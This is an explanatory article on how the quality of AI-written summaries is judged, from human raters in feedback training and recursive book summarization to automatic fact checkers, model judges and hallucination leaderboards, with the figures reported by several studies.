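Scale AI, which supplied the raters, checked for careless ones by mixing in test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, and it removed freelancers who did badly. The test questions used summaries from the original model, so they became easier to recognize as training changed the style of new summaries. The reward model also learned from new choices almost as soon as they came in, so some of a poor rater's choices might have influenced the training before Scale identified that rater.

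### Closer contact with the raters

Stiennon and colleagues instead sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained the model between batches, which left time to check the work. During paid training, new raters saw which summary the researchers preferred and why. The researchers kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest.

The researchers paid raters by the hour, which reduced the incentive to rush. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and discuss disagreements with the researchers in video calls. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see whose judgments differed from the others'. Raters also had to write down their interpretations of the summaries before reading the post, which probably helped because they couldn't do this by looking for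 copied sentences.

On pairs of summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation, raters and researchers now agreed 77% of the time. Two researchers agreed 73% of the time. These numbers look far better than those of the earlier study, but with two summaries to choose from, people agree half the time by chance. With four, they agree a quarter of the time. A rough correction is:

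- corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

The result is 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Pair | Four summaries, 2019 | Corrected | Two summaries, 2020 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater and researcher | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

Even the corrected figures aren't strictly comparable. The summaries came from different models, and Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person had no preference. But the researchers agreed with one another at similar rates in both studies, which suggests that the second task was not much easier. The large improvement in agreement between raters and researchers is therefore probably real.

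The 77% was also higher than usual. Across all the comparisons used to train the reward model, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time, ranging from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. On pairs from the final feedback model, two raters agreed only 60% of the time, give or take about six points. So as a summarizer improves, each new comparison becomes a less reliable guide to which summary is better.

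A rater who agreed with the researchers was not necessarily right, because Stiennon and colleagues used their own judgment as the standard. They defined the task as writing summaries that were as good as possible in their view. They considered this acceptable for summaries but not for tasks where people disagree more deeply about what the model should do. For those, they recommended hiring raters from the groups that the technology affects. Their own raters were a fairly narrow group. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino and about 85% had a university degree.

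### What more labels can fix

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them rushed or misread, but even careful raters can disagree because they care about different things. Taking the majority of several labels for each comparison works well against carelessness, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater on the same comparisons.

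A simple model predicts almost exactly this gain. Suppose one summary in each pair is really better, and every rater and researcher independently picks it 83% of the time. Two people then agree on 0.83² + 0.17², or 72%, of the pairs. The majority of three raters picks the better summary 92% of the time, so it agrees with a researcher on 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17, or 78%. This doesn't prove that carelessness caused the disagreement, because the numbers would be the same if nobody made a mistake and 83% of people preferred the same summary in each pair.

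Although combining several raters' labels improved agreement with researchers, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible. Training a reward model already averages over many raters to some extent. On the pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, their larger reward model agreed with researchers 78% of the time, as often as a single rater did. Groups of at least three raters reached 84%. Discarding the labels of raters who often disagreed with the researchers did not improve the reward model. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful than the others but still helped.

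Differing priorities are harder to deal with. In the wedding-dress example, four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the incomplete one, but all seven may have been careful. The four could cite the written instructions, which put "essence" first, clarity second and accuracy third, while the other three could reply that a summary shouldn't make things up.

If the researchers had asked only three of these seven people, chosen at random, the majority would have picked the accurate summary 37% of the time. More raters would give a better estimate of how opinion splits, but they wouldn't settle which summary is better. The reward model can represent the split only as a difference between two scores, and for a vote of four to three, its loss is lowest when the summary with four votes scores 0.29 higher. That difference reflects a slight preference but not the reason for it, which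 is that one summary is false and the other is incomplete.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters for something less ambiguous than a choice, such as a description of what is wrong with a summary or a correction of it. People who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both exist. In the wedding example, all seven might have agreed that the first summary invents a doubt and that the second leaves out the bridal party.

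### Learning from comparisons that divide raters

Developers could train only on comparisons where raters agree. Gooding and Mansoor tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected.

Agreement depends on the summaries as well as on the raters. One comparison split 22 raters evenly. In both summaries, the poster asked whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones on a road trip across the United States, and in one the poster also asked for the best route. All 22 raters made the same choice in another comparison, which was based on a post by someone dating a married man who was separated from his wife but still lived with her. The losing summary left out the separation and included the confusing sentence "This is not what friends see when they look at me."

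Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models of 13 billion parameters, each on a different set of 2,000 comparisons. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one covered the range of agreement found in the full data, and one was chosen at random. The model trained on the full range was the most accurate on 1,267 other comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst.

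They also compared the models' scores with the expert ratings of news summaries by Fabbri and colleagues. These are the taus for the most accurate version of each model:

| Training comparisons | Faithfulness | Relevance | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | 0.29 | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.27 |
| Highest agreement | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Full range | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
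| Random | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

Gooding and Mansoor found that reward models trained on comparisons with high rater agreement were best at judging faithfulness, while those trained on the full range of agreement were best at judging relevance and coherence. They suggest that when one summary is plainly worse, the reward model can learn to spot superficial faults and little else. They propose generating these easy comparisons automatically and leaving the difficult ones to people.

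The poor result for the lowest-agreement set is convincing, because when raters split 11 to 11, the label is close to a coin toss. The differences between the other three sets are less certain. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random set had nearly the same spread of agreement as the full-range set, yet its tau for faithfulness was 0.69, compared with 0.35 for the full-range set. Sets that similar should give similar results, so much of the variation may be noise.

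They also used the reward models to train small summarizers, and the full-range set again gave the best results and the lowest-agreement set the worst. But they judged the summaries by ROUGE scores, which are weak evidence that people would have preferred them.

### Errors that most raters miss

Some errors cause little disagreement because most raters don't notice them. Adding raters then makes the majority label look more reliable, even though it is wrong more often. Suppose 70% of raters would miss a false detail and prefer the summary that contains it. A majority of three raters would prefer that summary 78% of the time, and a majority of nine would prefer it 90% of the time.

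Confident wording can make errors harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write text in more and less assertive styles, then compared the errors crowd workers marked with the researchers' own careful annotations. The crowd workers missed more factual errors in the more assertive text. Factual errors also had too little effect on overall preference scores. The researchers found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive, as one would expect if raters mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

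Raters misled by a confident tone favour summaries that may be false. This mistake differs from the copying that Ziegler and colleagues found, because raters who check for copying favour summaries that are dull but mostly true. A simple program can detect copying, but a researcher has to compare a summary with its source to find a confident error.

Checking a summary against its source is hard even for people whose only job is to find errors. *MSumBench* (2025), a benchmark of English and Chinese summaries from several domains, uses a debate between language models to improve its human annotation because the task requires complex reasoning. A debate can reveal a discrepancy that a person has overlooked, but not an error that the models also miss.

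### When the reader trusts the summary over memory

Raters can check a summary against its source, but someone who reads a summary of a meeting or an incident may have only their memory to check it against. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether an inaccurate summary can change that memory.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries of two nearly identical animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. One clip lasts 25 seconds, and the collision is the only thing that happens in it. Of the 20 summaries, 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. An omission like this is easy to miss in an otherwise fluent summary, because every sentence in it can be true.

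In a separate experiment, about 330 people watched a video, later read an AI-generated summary that was either accurate or misleading, and then took a test of what they remembered from the video. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports 84% accuracy after an accurate summary and 45% after a misleading one. According to SUN MEDIA's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, participants read the summary 24 to 48 hours after the video, and telling them that AI had written it made no difference.

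Part of the gap may come from accurate summaries refreshing people's memories, so the misleading summaries may not account for all 39 points. The experiment also used videos, and current systems may summarize text more reliably. But the experiment exposes a weakness in the common plan of having a person catch the AI's mistakes. Sim and colleagues warn that the mistakes can distort the memory that person relies on. A police officer can avoid this problem by checking a summary against the recording rather than against memory.

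An earlier experiment found a weaker effect. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that participants read an article and later answered 15 questions, five of them about false information. Misleading summaries increased false memories only slightly, and the increase could have been due to chance. Participants who had discussed the article with a misleading chatbot formed the most false memories.

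## Summaries of books, which raters cannot check by rereading

A rater can reread a Reddit post in about a minute, but a novel takes days. In an OpenAI study of book summaries, people took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it. After reading, a rater still has to find the passages that support or contradict each statement in the summary. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports that finding this evidence was the slowest part of checking summaries for faithfulness, and a novel has far more text to search. Feedback training needs tens of thousands of comparisons, so paying raters to read a new book for each one would be too expensive.

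### Summarizing the summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, broke the task into steps short enough for a rater to check. Their program cuts a book into pieces, and a model summarizes each piece. The model then summarizes groups of those summaries, and repeats this until a single summary is left. These are rough numbers for a typical book:

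| Level | What the model summarizes | Summaries per book | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book | 200 | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 3 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | 1 | 384 tokens |

The same model, a version of GPT-3, wrote the summaries at every level. It could process only 2,048 tokens at once, so its input never included more than a small part of the book. For context, the program also added as many summaries of the preceding parts as would fit.

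The training was much the same as for Reddit posts, except that raters also wrote the summaries the model first learned to imitate. At each step, the rater read only the text the model had summarized, either a passage of the book or a set of summaries. The researchers started with the openings of books and moved up a level once the summaries at the current level were good enough to build on.

### An illustration of the time saved

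Wu and colleagues recorded how long the work took, which allows a rough estimate of the saving. Suppose raters have 1,000 hours, and compare three pairs of summaries for each text they read:

- With whole books, the reading takes 12 hours and the three comparisons about 5 minutes. The raters get through about 83 books and make about 250 comparisons.
- With the smaller steps, the reading and three comparisons together take 10 to 15 minutes. At 12.5 minutes, the raters make 14,400 comparisons.

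In this illustration, the smaller steps yield 58 times as many comparisons.

This saves time in training, where researchers can pick a few steps from each of many books, but it doesn't make the summary of any particular book faster to check. Reading a 600-token passage and comparing two summaries of it takes about four minutes, so doing this for all 200 pieces of a book would take over 13 hours, longer than reading the book.

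### Ratings from people who had read the books

Raters had to read the books to judge the final summaries. Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two raters read each book, which must have taken nearly 1,000 hours in total. Each rater wrote a summary, then scored the models' summaries and the other rater's summary from 1 to 7.

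The best model, with 175 billion parameters, got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. On average, its summaries were far worse than the human ones. The abstract's claim that the model matched human quality for about 5% of books means only that it occasionally got a score that human summaries also sometimes got.

Feedback training clearly beat imitation alone at 175 billion parameters, and by less at 6 billion. But the feedback models had also learned from much more data, so the researchers ran a fairer test, which Stiennon and colleagues had been unable to afford. They trained 6-billion-parameter models to summarize the opening passages of books, either on written summaries alone or on equal numbers of written summaries and comparisons. A written summary took a rater about 6.5 minutes, including the reading, and a comparison about 1.8 minutes. At those rates, the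 data would have taken this long to collect:

| Imitation alone | Imitation and feedback | Better summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 written summaries (1,080 hours) | 5,000 written summaries, 5,000 comparisons (690 hours) | About equal |
| 20,000 written summaries (2,170 hours) | 10,000 written summaries, 10,000 comparisons (1,380 hours) | Imitation and feedback |

Extra written summaries helped less and less, so once the model had 5,000 to 10,000 of them to imitate, comparisons became a better use of raters' time. But the test covered only short passages, which raters could check in full.

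### Errors that pass from level to level

Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes at each level carry over to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each level makes 5% of the true statements false and corrects none of the false ones. After four levels, 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the statements would still be true.

Raters at the higher levels can't catch most of these errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The short passage didn't make this clear, and the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A rater judging the next summary up would accept a marriage proposal in it because the input also contained one.

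Some inherited errors show up as contradictions. One summary of Yaa Gyasi's novel *Transcendent Kingdom* begins with the narrator's brother Buzz dying of a heroin overdose three months after the family emigrated. Later in the summary, a basketball player called Nana also dies of an overdose. The summary by a person who had read the book mentions only one brother, Nana, who became addicted to painkillers after a basketball injury in high school.

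Splitting a book also loses anything spread thinly across it. If resentment between two characters builds through small details, each may be too minor to include in the summary of its passage, and the resentment never reaches the final summary. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

The model sometimes filled gaps with details from its training data. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* mentioned characters who appear only in the original trilogy. When the researchers gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many names changed, including Voldemort's, it still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

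A model trained only on the opening section of each book, up to level 1, summarized whole books about as well as one trained on every level, even though more feedback at the higher levels should have helped with some of these problems. Wu and colleagues couldn't fully explain this. One possible reason is that the higher-level comparisons were less reliable, since raters agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

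### Models that point out flaws

Another way to help raters is to leave the text whole and have a model suggest what might be wrong with the summary. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to do this by imitating critiques that people had written. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

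The summaries answered questions about a passage, such as what its setting was. For each question, the researchers used one summary by the model, one by a person, and one in which the same person had deliberately hidden a flaw. Some raters looked for flaws on their own, while others also saw up to eight critiques by the model. Raters with critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found a flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for raters without critiques, and gave the model's summaries an average score of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

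Raters might simply have accepted whatever the model suggested, so the people who had written the misleading summaries checked whether the raters' criticisms were valid. They judged 71% valid when raters had seen the model's critiques and 73% when raters had not, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. Critiques raised the share of planted flaws that raters found from 27% to 45%, a large improvement that still left more than half undetected.

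Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can recognize flaws that it doesn't state. The model wrote two summaries, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. For the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, and people judged which critique pointed out the more serious flaw. Choosing by the model's estimates gave better summaries than choosing by its critiques, and the gap was about the same for small and large models.

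The gap suggests that the model could detect flaws it didn't describe, but the researchers note that it may instead have learned to recognize the writing style of raters whose summaries tended to be poor. The result also varied by task, and the model's critiques were the better guide when it was adding six-digit numbers.

The passages were at most 3,840 tokens long, and raters needed no more than about ten minutes for each task. The critiques therefore helped people with texts they could have checked themselves, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for a novel.

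### Checking book summaries claim by claim

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reduced the cost of reading by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure. The 14 readers chose 26 books published in 2023 or 2024, averaging 121,000 tokens. Five models summarized each book by merging summaries of its parts, as Wu and colleagues' model had done. GPT-4 then split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers labelled each one, usually with a quotation from the book as evidence. Checking all five summaries of a book took about 11 hours and cost $200.

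| Model | Tokens of the book read at a time | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Summaries faulted for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 16% | 5% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 12% | 8% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 13% | 11% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 17% | 11% | 65% |

Claude's summaries contained about 23 claims each, so a typical one still had two that the book didn't fully support. Only five of the 130 summaries were faithful throughout. GPT-4 Turbo was no more accurate than GPT-4, even though it read the book in pieces 50 times as large. Claude and GPT-4 Turbo tended to give too much space to the end of the book, whereas Wu and colleagues' model had favoured the beginning.

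Asking readers for one verdict on each summary would have been quicker, but people may be too lenient when they judge a whole summary. By a strict definition, one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (2026) used five language models to judge summaries sentence by sentence and found that people's overall verdicts matched the average of these judgments better than they matched the strict rule. This suggests leniency, but the models' own mistakes could produce the same pattern, because one true sentence wrongly marked false fails a good summary under the strict rule but barely changes the average.

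### How automatic checkers did on the same claims

Even at $40 a summary, human checking costs too much for routine use, so Kim and colleagues tested whether a language model could label the claims instead. They gave models different kinds of evidence for 723 claims about seven of the books. Readers had marked 69 of these claims as unfaithful. The scores are F1, which falls when a model misses unfaithful claims or flags faithful ones.

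| Checker | Evidence | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Readers' quotations | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Passages found by a search program | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Whole book | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Whole book | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The 0.96 is only slightly better than the 0.95 a program would score by calling every claim faithful, because nine in ten claims were. The last column matters more because it measures how well a checker detects false claims. If a checker with an F1 of 0.58 missed false claims as often as it wrongly flagged faithful ones, it would miss 42% of the false claims, and 42% of its warnings would be wrong.

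A search program is bad at checking these summaries because the evidence is often scattered or only implied. One summary claimed that a character's father was pressing him to join the family business. The reader rejected this because the father bribes people to get his son his dream job, evidence that is hard to find by searching for the words of the claim. Half of the unfaithful claims the researchers analysed took this kind of indirect reasoning to reject.

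### Whole books in one prompt

Some models can now read an entire book at once, which removes the need to merge summaries. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarize 25 classics, once from the full text and once from memory, given only the title and author. Model judges generally found the full-text summaries more complete, but they sometimes preferred the summaries from memory for a few books, including *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* when Gemini was the summarizer. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were unfinished.

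The judges compared the summaries only for completeness and didn't have the book, so they could have counted an invented event as extra coverage. These results can't show whether summaries have become more faithful since Kim and colleagues' study. But they illustrate why that study used new books, since a model may be able to summarize a famous book well without relying much on the text.

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) found that merged summaries were generally more faithful when the model was given source passages along with the partial summaries, as one would expect from the *Pride and Prejudice* error. But the study relied mostly on automatic scores, and people checked the summaries of only one book because of the cost.

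Automatic checking has improved since 2024, though tests of it differ in difficulty. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) introduced NoCha, a test made of pairs of similar claims about recent novels, one true and one false. A model must label both claims correctly, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. GPT-4o, the best model at first, scored 55.8%. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 67.4% by February 2025, still far below human readers.

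Pham and colleagues trained small models to do this checking. To make training examples, they had larger models condense books into outlines and summaries, then write true and false claims from these. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28% to 76% on new claims made the same way. On NoCha, whose claims people wrote, accuracy rose only from 16.5% to 32.2%, not far above guessing. The researchers suggest that people write claims about details that the outlines, and therefore the training claims, leave out.

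*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can tell accurate summaries from false ones, using Chinese and English fiction of up to about 100,000 tokens. Its main score averages the share of accurate summaries a model accepts and the share of false ones it rejects, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
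| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.59 | 0.58 |

*LongNovel* reports that accuracy falls as the text gets longer, except for its best model. The test has only 100 summaries at the greatest length, so DeepSeek's true score could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.90. It also omits the strongest models available by the end of 2026, which may do better. A model made many of the false summaries by inserting up to three kinds of error into human-written ones, and these errors may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes models make on their own. Taken at face value, a score of 0.83 means that a checker that errs equally often on false and accurate summaries would accept 17 of every 100 false ones and reject 17 of every 100 accurate ones.

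## Fact checkers and model judges as replacements for ROUGE

Most of the programs researchers now use in place of ROUGE need no reference summary. A fact checker compares the summary with its source and looks for statements that the source doesn't support. A model judge is a language model prompted to score summaries or choose between them, and it can rate coverage and coherence as well as faithfulness. These programs often match human judgments better than ROUGE does, but they miss many errors in strong models' summaries.

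### One false sentence, checked three ways

In the Penholt news item, the bridge repairs take five months. Suppose a model summarizes the item as "A rusting bridge in Penholt will shut for two months, and nearby shops fear losing trade."

An entailment checker tests whether the source implies this sentence, using a neural network trained on pairs of short texts to predict whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Such networks did badly on summaries at first. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) blamed this on researchers giving whole documents to networks trained on single sentences. Their method splits the source and the summary into sentences, scores pairs of sentences and combines the scores. None of the five sentences in the Penholt item implies the false summary, so it should get a low score.

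On six collections of labelled summaries, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, five points better than earlier work. Balanced accuracy, like *LongNovel*'s main score, averages how often a checker accepts faithful summaries and how often it rejects unfaithful ones.

Comparing sentences in pairs can also lower the score of a true summary. If the Penholt summary had "five months", it would be correct, but no single source sentence would imply it, because it combines facts from four sentences.

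A question-answering checker turns the summary into questions. In QAGS, a method from 2020, a model answers each question once from the summary and once from the source, and the two answers are compared. If the question is how long the bridge will shut, the model would answer "two months" from the summary and "five months" from the source, which exposes the error. But if the only question is who fears losing trade, the answers match and the checker misses the error. The checker must also treat "nearby shops" and "shop owners near the bridge" as the same answer.

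A claim-level checker splits the summary into short statements and verifies each one:

- The bridge in Penholt is rusting.
- The bridge will shut.
- It will shut for two months.
- Nearby shops fear losing trade.

If the source supports three of a summary's four claims, the summary scores 0.75, and a reader can see which claim is unsupported. FActScore, an early method of this kind, verified facts in biographies against outside evidence. MiniCheck made verification cheaper by training a small model on examples of unsupported claims created with GPT-4. The small model matched GPT-4 at checking claims against a document.

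Splitting a summary into separate claims can hide errors in how its facts are connected. Suppose an article says that buses will use the coast road because the council is closing the bridge. A summary that says "Buses will use the coast road, so the council is closing the bridge" reverses cause and effect, but a program that splits it at "so" gets two true claims. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), checkers now detect coarse errors such as swapped names, but reversed causes, shifted quantities and events in the wrong order remain hard to detect reliably.

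Splitting a summary into claims also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, independently of one another, it will reject 26% of faithful summaries that contain ten claims. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared checking claims separately with checking the whole summary on four datasets. Splitting raised the average balanced accuracy of a small version of MiniCheck from 62.5% to 68.8%, but lowered that of a version about 20 times larger from 73.5% to 71.2%. GPT-4o also did better when asked about the whole summary, although the prompts differed in other ways.

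### Omissions and true additions

The summary "A bridge in Penholt will shut" would pass all of these checks, though it leaves out nearly everything a reader would want to know. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid every error they measure by copying the article. In the patent study by Nguyen and colleagues, BART and Pegasus often left out critical details, and their summaries were rated high for accuracy but low for coverage.

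A question-answering checker can also look for omissions by writing questions from the source and trying to answer them from the summary. QuestEval works in both directions, but in Nguyen and colleagues' tests the correlation (tau) between its scores and people's ratings of coverage ranged from only −0.36 to 0.20. A long source can yield hundreds of questions, and the program has to select the ones that matter, which even careful raters disagree about.

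Checkers also have trouble with true statements that are not in the source. The journalists who wrote XSum's reference summaries often added a first name or a date, and a strict checker would mark those summaries as unfaithful. FaithBench, a collection of difficult summaries labelled by people, has a separate category for additions supported by general knowledge. The best checker that Tamber and colleagues built flagged 34 of 84 such summaries. Flagging such additions would be right in a summary of a medical record, where nothing should come from outside, but might be pointless in a news summary that gives a politician's first name.

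### Prompting a model to judge

A model judge can score several qualities without a separate program for each. Nguyen and colleagues give the model a definition of clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, each a sentence or two long, followed by the source and the summary. They ask it to score each quality from 1 to 5, with a short explanation that cites evidence from the summary.

G-Eval (2023), the best-known early judge of this kind, had GPT-4 write out its reasoning before entering a score in a form. *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* (Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz, 2025) compared G-Eval's published ratings of the SummEval summaries with ratings by three newer but smaller OpenAI models. GPT-4's ratings correlated best with human ratings. The smaller models' tau correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 for relevance and from 0.16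 to 0.28 for coherence, so even the best of them was a poor substitute for a human rater.

A judge can also compare two summaries and pick the better one. Comparisons can separate summaries that would get the same score, and such ties are common when most summaries are good. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, average scores for new summaries from five datasets were all between 4.07 and 4.72 out of 5. But ranking ten systems on one article takes 45 comparisons, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while scoring them takes only ten judgments.

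### Where judges beat older checkers

Nguyen and colleagues used three open models as judges, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and combined their scores by majority vote. These are the taus between people's ratings and the scores from SummaC and from the three judges:

| Dataset | Faithfulness, SummaC | Faithfulness, judges | Coverage, SummaC | Coverage, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 23 models (SummEval) | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
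| Scientific papers (Arxiv) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Government reports (GovReport) | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Reddit posts (TLDR) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| News, one model (QAGS-XSUM) | 0.37 | 0.62 | – | – |
| News, one model (QAGS-CNN/DM) | 0.48 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Patents (PatentSumEval) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.95 |

On SummEval, a tau of 0.84 means the judges and the people ordered about 92% of the pairs of systems the same way. For coherence, the judges reached 0.57, compared with 0.12 for ROUGE-L. The Reddit figures are much lower, probably in part because they compare individual summaries, while the SummEval figures seem to compare the average scores of whole systems.

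Majority voting sometimes did worse than a single judge. On SummEval, the 32-billion-parameter judge alone did better on coverage (0.85) and coherence (0.76). On government reports, it reached 0.66 for faithfulness, almost twice the majority vote's figure.

The judges did badly on long documents, especially when rating coverage of government reports. Nguyen and colleagues say these reports average about 27,000 words, but this is probably a count of characters, since they also list an average of 105 words for XSum summaries, which are single sentences of about 23 words. The reports were probably closer to 4,500 words, which makes the failure more serious, because many documents that people want summarized are at least that long. Larger models may do better, as some did on the novels in *LongNovel*.

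### Which features of a summary the scores follow

A judge can agree with people for the wrong reasons. Sadeghi and colleagues measured simple properties of the SummEval summaries, such as their length and the number of difficult words, and looked for those that rose or fell with the scores from people and GPT models. The closest match for both was a measure they call conditional perplexity:

- conditional perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n)

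Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that a small language model assigns to each token of the summary, given the source and the earlier tokens. The formula averages the likelihood loss used in fine-tuning over the tokens, then exponentiates it to undo the logarithm. The result is low when the source makes the summary easy to predict.

People's relevance scores correlated with word-level properties, such as word count and difficulty, while their coherence scores correlated more with properties of sentences. The GPT models' scores correlated with word-level properties about equally for both qualities. This suggests that the models didn't separate coherence from relevance as clearly as people did, though a correlation can't show what a model bases its score on. For instance, a longer summary has more syllables, but it may score higher on relevance because it covers more.

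The researchers then told the judges which properties went with people's scores. This raised the taus of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano by 0.03 at most.

### Finding errors in strong models' summaries

Goyal and colleagues found in 2022 that the checkers of the time could not reliably evaluate GPT-3's summaries. FaithBench tests checkers on summaries by ten later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It uses 75 articles selected because existing checkers often disagreed on them, so it is harder than a random sample.

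Tamber and colleagues tested checkers and judges on FaithBench and on a set of summaries by older models such as BART and Pegasus. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a balanced accuracy of up to 82.6% on the older summaries but no more than 68.8% on FaithBench. Part of that drop comes from FaithBench's choice of difficult articles.

They then showed the judge nine other summaries of the same article, with the errors marked by people, before it judged each summary. Its balanced accuracy rose to 84%. It caught 322 of the 396 summaries with clear errors and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 faithful ones. This method, which they call FaithJudge, suits a leaderboard that reuses the same articles, but it can't check a summary of a new document, because nobody has marked the errors in other summaries of that document.

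LLM-AggreFact is a larger test, with 29,320 claims from 11 datasets of summaries, answers and other text. As of November 15, 2026, the best published checker had a balanced accuracy of 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report the same figure in *GauntletScore* for a system they sell. The system combines the answers of three models from different companies and counts evidence against a claim only if two of the models agree.

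Fact checkers with similar overall scores can make different kinds of error. Averaged over the 11 datasets, Hobbs and Hinson's full system caught 77% of unsupported claims and accepted 82% of supported ones. One of its three models, used alone, caught 67% and accepted 89%. The difference was larger on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, where the full system caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims and the single model 21. The sample is small, but the leading system still missed over 40% of the unsupported claims in this familiar kind of text.

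These rates also mean that most warnings would be false alarms if errors were rare. Suppose a set of summaries contains 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. At its average rates, the full system would catch about 39 of the 50 but also flag about 172 supported claims, so fewer than one in five warnings would point to a real error.

### What a hallucination rate measures

Vectara, a company that sells a checker, uses it to rank language models by their "hallucination rate", the share of their summaries that the checker marks as unfaithful. Its current test set has over 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sport, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara instructs each model to use only the information in the passage and not to infer anything. The rate excludes articles that the model declines to summarize, so Vectara also reports how often each model answers.

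Stronger models have not done better on this test. When Vectara introduced the new articles, the lowest rate was 3.3%, for the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Hobbs and Hinson report that on October 22, 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had 5.6%.

Capable models may be more inclined to draw conclusions that the passage doesn't state, which the prompt forbids. But the checker's mistakes also affect the share of summaries it flags. If it wrongly flagged one faithful summary in ten, a model that never made an error would still have 10% of its summaries flagged.

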